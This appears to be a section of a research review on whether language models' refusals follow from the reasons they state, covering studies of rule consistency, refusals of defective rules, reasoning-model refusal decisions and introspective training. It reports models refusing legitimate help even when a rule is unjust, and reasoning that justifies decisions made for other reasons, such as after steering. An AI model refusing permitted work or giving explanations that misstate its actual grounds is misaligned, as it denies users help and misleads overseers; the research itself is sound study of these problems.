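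If a model states its rules in advance, researchers can check whether it follows them. Mittal (2026) asked four models how they handle 45 categories of harm, then compared their answers with their behaviour (*Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*). On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the scores ranged from 0.245 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.80 for o4-mini, a reasoning model. But o4-mini's score excludes the 29% of categories for which it could not state a usable rule.

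Most of the test requests were reworded versions of SORRY-Bench prompts, including translations, so a low score partly reflects a failure to recognise harm in an unusual form. GPT-4.1 refused 67% of the original prompts but only 23% of the variants. A model can hold a rule but fail to recognise that a request falls under it. Still, the stated rules poorly predicted what three of the four models would do.

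The evidence on models' explanations in general is more encouraging. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that these explanations help predict models' behaviour, and that faithfulness may increase during post-training. It also cautions that this may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

### When the rule is unjust

*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) is the closest published study to one that edits the fact a refusal cites. It includes 1,290 cases in which a user wants to get around a rule set by, for example, a government, a landlord or an employer. The rule is fair in some cases, and in the rest it is unjust, imposed by a body with no authority to do so, or clearly defective in some other way. If models refuse because breaking a legitimate rule is wrong, they should help much more often when the rule is defective.

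| Measure, across 18 model configurations | Fair rule | Defective rule |
|---|---|---|
| Model helps | 4.2% | 24.6% |
| Model discusses whether the rule deserves to be followed | 4.5% | 57.5% |

The models noticed defects in rules far more often than they acted on those defects. They discussed the defect in 56.5% of their refusals to help with defective rules. That figure is probably too high, because human reviewers found that the AI judge credited models with such discussion too readily.

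Pattison and colleagues conclude that refusal is decoupled from the models' ability to reason about rules, but their figures suggest that the two are weakly linked. The gap between fair and defective rules grew to 33 points in cases where helping required no independently dangerous knowledge. Models may also have had other grounds for refusing, such as legal danger to the user. The judge found that about 70% of the responses that didn't help cited some separate harm, although the researchers suspect that it overcounted.

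Averages can obscure a model's general readiness to help. Grok-4 helped in 58% of the cases with defective rules but also in 33.5% of those with fair ones. The cases were separate stories rather than matched requests, so the two groups may also differ in wording, stakes and method. The models had been through their developers' full training, so the study doesn't show whether refusal pairs caused any of the pattern.

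Experiments that change the facts in a question may produce no refusals for researchers to study. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) altered the evidence in medical questions, making some of the questions potentially hazardous, but an AI judge found no refusals in a sample of 1,600 answers.

### Where reasoning models decide

A reasoning model writes its reasoning before it answers, so a stated reason can come early enough to affect the decision. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested whether it does. For each harmful or borderline request, they sampled five pieces of reasoning, then five answers from each piece. They scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance) and measured the standard deviation of the scores with and without the reasoning held fixed.

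| Model | Spread over all answers to a request | Average spread with the reasoning fixed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.045 | 0.003 |

The first three models are distilled, meaning they learned to reason by imitating a larger model. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b with deliberative alignment, using supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Neither method trains on refusal pairs.

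With the reasoning fixed, gpt-oss-20b almost always made the same decision, while the spread in the distilled models fell by 38% to 49%. Some of that fall comes from how the spread is calculated and would appear even if the reasoning had no influence. For example, if one answer in 25 fully complies and the rest are refusals, the overall spread is 0.20, but the average spread within the five groups is 0.08.

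Individual requests provide firmer evidence. For one request about identity theft, the distilled Llama model wrote five pieces of reasoning, and ten further answers were sampled from each. All ten answers complied fully for two of the pieces and all ten refused for the other three, a pattern that would almost never occur by chance.

In this model, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined the outcome. When the reasoning opened by noting that someone was asking how to commit identity theft, the average score over 15 continuations was 0.00. When it opened by treating the question as the model's own puzzle, the score was 0.98. The same two openings gave 0.13 and 1.00 in the Qwen model distilled from the same teacher. In gpt-oss-20b, the decision formed more gradually during the reasoning. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose requests whose outcomes depended heavily on the reasoning, so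 the results don't show how common this sensitivity is.

### A cause, or a trigger that has moved

These experiments show that the written text affects the decision, but the effect may come from something other than the reason the text gives. If two opening sentences name the same crime and neither mentions a victim, yet one leads to refusal and the other to compliance, the opening sentence is acting much like a surface trigger, except that the model wrote it.

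The harm may still drive the refusal, with the opening affecting only whether the model considers that harm. Noting that someone else is asking may lead the model to assess the request, while treating it as a puzzle may lead it straight to a solution. To test this, researchers could keep the opening that leads to refusal and make the request harmless. If the model still refused, it would be responding to the phrase rather than to any harm.

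Work on other decisions suggests that the answer depends on the model. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could often predict whether a reasoning model would call a tool by looking at its activations before it had written any reasoning. When they steered the activations and the decision flipped, the reasoning often justified the new choice. By contrast, *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-20b's activations before reasoning mostly predicted its final answer less accurately than those of ordinary chat models did, and that steering them hardly changed the answer. That fits the gradual refusals in the same model, though neither study tested refusal.

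*Beyond a Single Direction* finds that in one distilled model, existing reasoning that favoured refusal partly counteracted steering, but steering was more effective when the model could rewrite its reasoning while being steered. The written reasoning therefore helps maintain the decision, but steering can change that reasoning too.

### Training a model to predict its own refusals

Instead of judging explanations after the fact, developers could train models to give explanations that pass the test. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, ran Qwen3-8B on each input with and without one cue, such as a hint, and recorded whether its response changed. They then used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to predict the result:

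loss = −log π(e | q) + λ KL(π₀(·|x) ‖ π(·|x))

Here q is the question of what would happen if the cue were removed, and e is the recorded result. The second term keeps the model's ordinary behaviour on input x close to that of the original model, π₀.

The model's behaviour still drifted during training, so some recorded explanations no longer described it. In the refusal experiment, the cue was a system prompt giving the user's role, such as a sex-education teacher or an assistant at a children's homework club. When the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the model's explanation matched its current behaviour 63% of the time. On two tests of deference to users, it did so 79% and 82% of the time. Before training, the model's explanations were right only 14% to 18% of the time on the three tasks, even with examples in the prompt.

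The explanations also did not get worse when Guo and colleagues added SFT on harmful requests with direct refusals. This is promising for using the method alongside refusal training, but they did not test preference pairs. The task is also easier than explaining a refusal from scratch, because the question includes the cue, so the model doesn't have to work out which fact mattered.

Cases in which the role turned an answer into a refusal were extremely rare in the refusal data, and the model never learned to predict one. A related problem is that heavily safety-trained models refuse nearly every adversarial request regardless of context. The correct prediction is then almost always "no change", which a model can learn to repeat without examining its own behaviour.

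Matched requests could test whether the stated reason drives the refusal. A developer could start with a request the model answers, such as help getting back onto a wifi network, and add that the network belongs to a neighbour who has said no.

### The missing edit

No published study appears to have edited only the stated reason within a model's reasoning and then measured refusal. *Beyond a Single Direction* reports that the reasoning before refusals stressed ethical objections, but it did not test whether the model still refused without them. Hu and colleagues came close when they tried to make a model skip its reasoning and found that it still refused almost everything, but skipping all the reasoning can't show what any one sentence contributes.

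A direct experiment would start with reasoning that leads a model to refuse the wifi hack because the neighbour has not agreed. Researchers would edit one part of that reasoning, stop the model from adding more, and sample many final answers.

| Edit to the reasoning | If the stated reason drives the refusal | If the opening phrase drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove every mention of consent | Refusal falls | Refusal stays the same |
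| Replace the objection with an irrelevant one of equal length | Refusal falls | Refusal stays the same |
| Reword the opening and keep the objection | Refusal stays the same | Refusal falls |

Even a clear result would show only that the answer depends on the written reason. The reason must also depend on the facts. To test this, the researchers would need to change whether the neighbour consents in the request and let the model reason again. If the model wrote "the neighbour has not agreed" in both cases, it would be refusing because of a reason it gives whether or not the neighbour consents. Running both tests on one model before and after DPO on refusal pairs would show whether the pairs strengthened either dependence.
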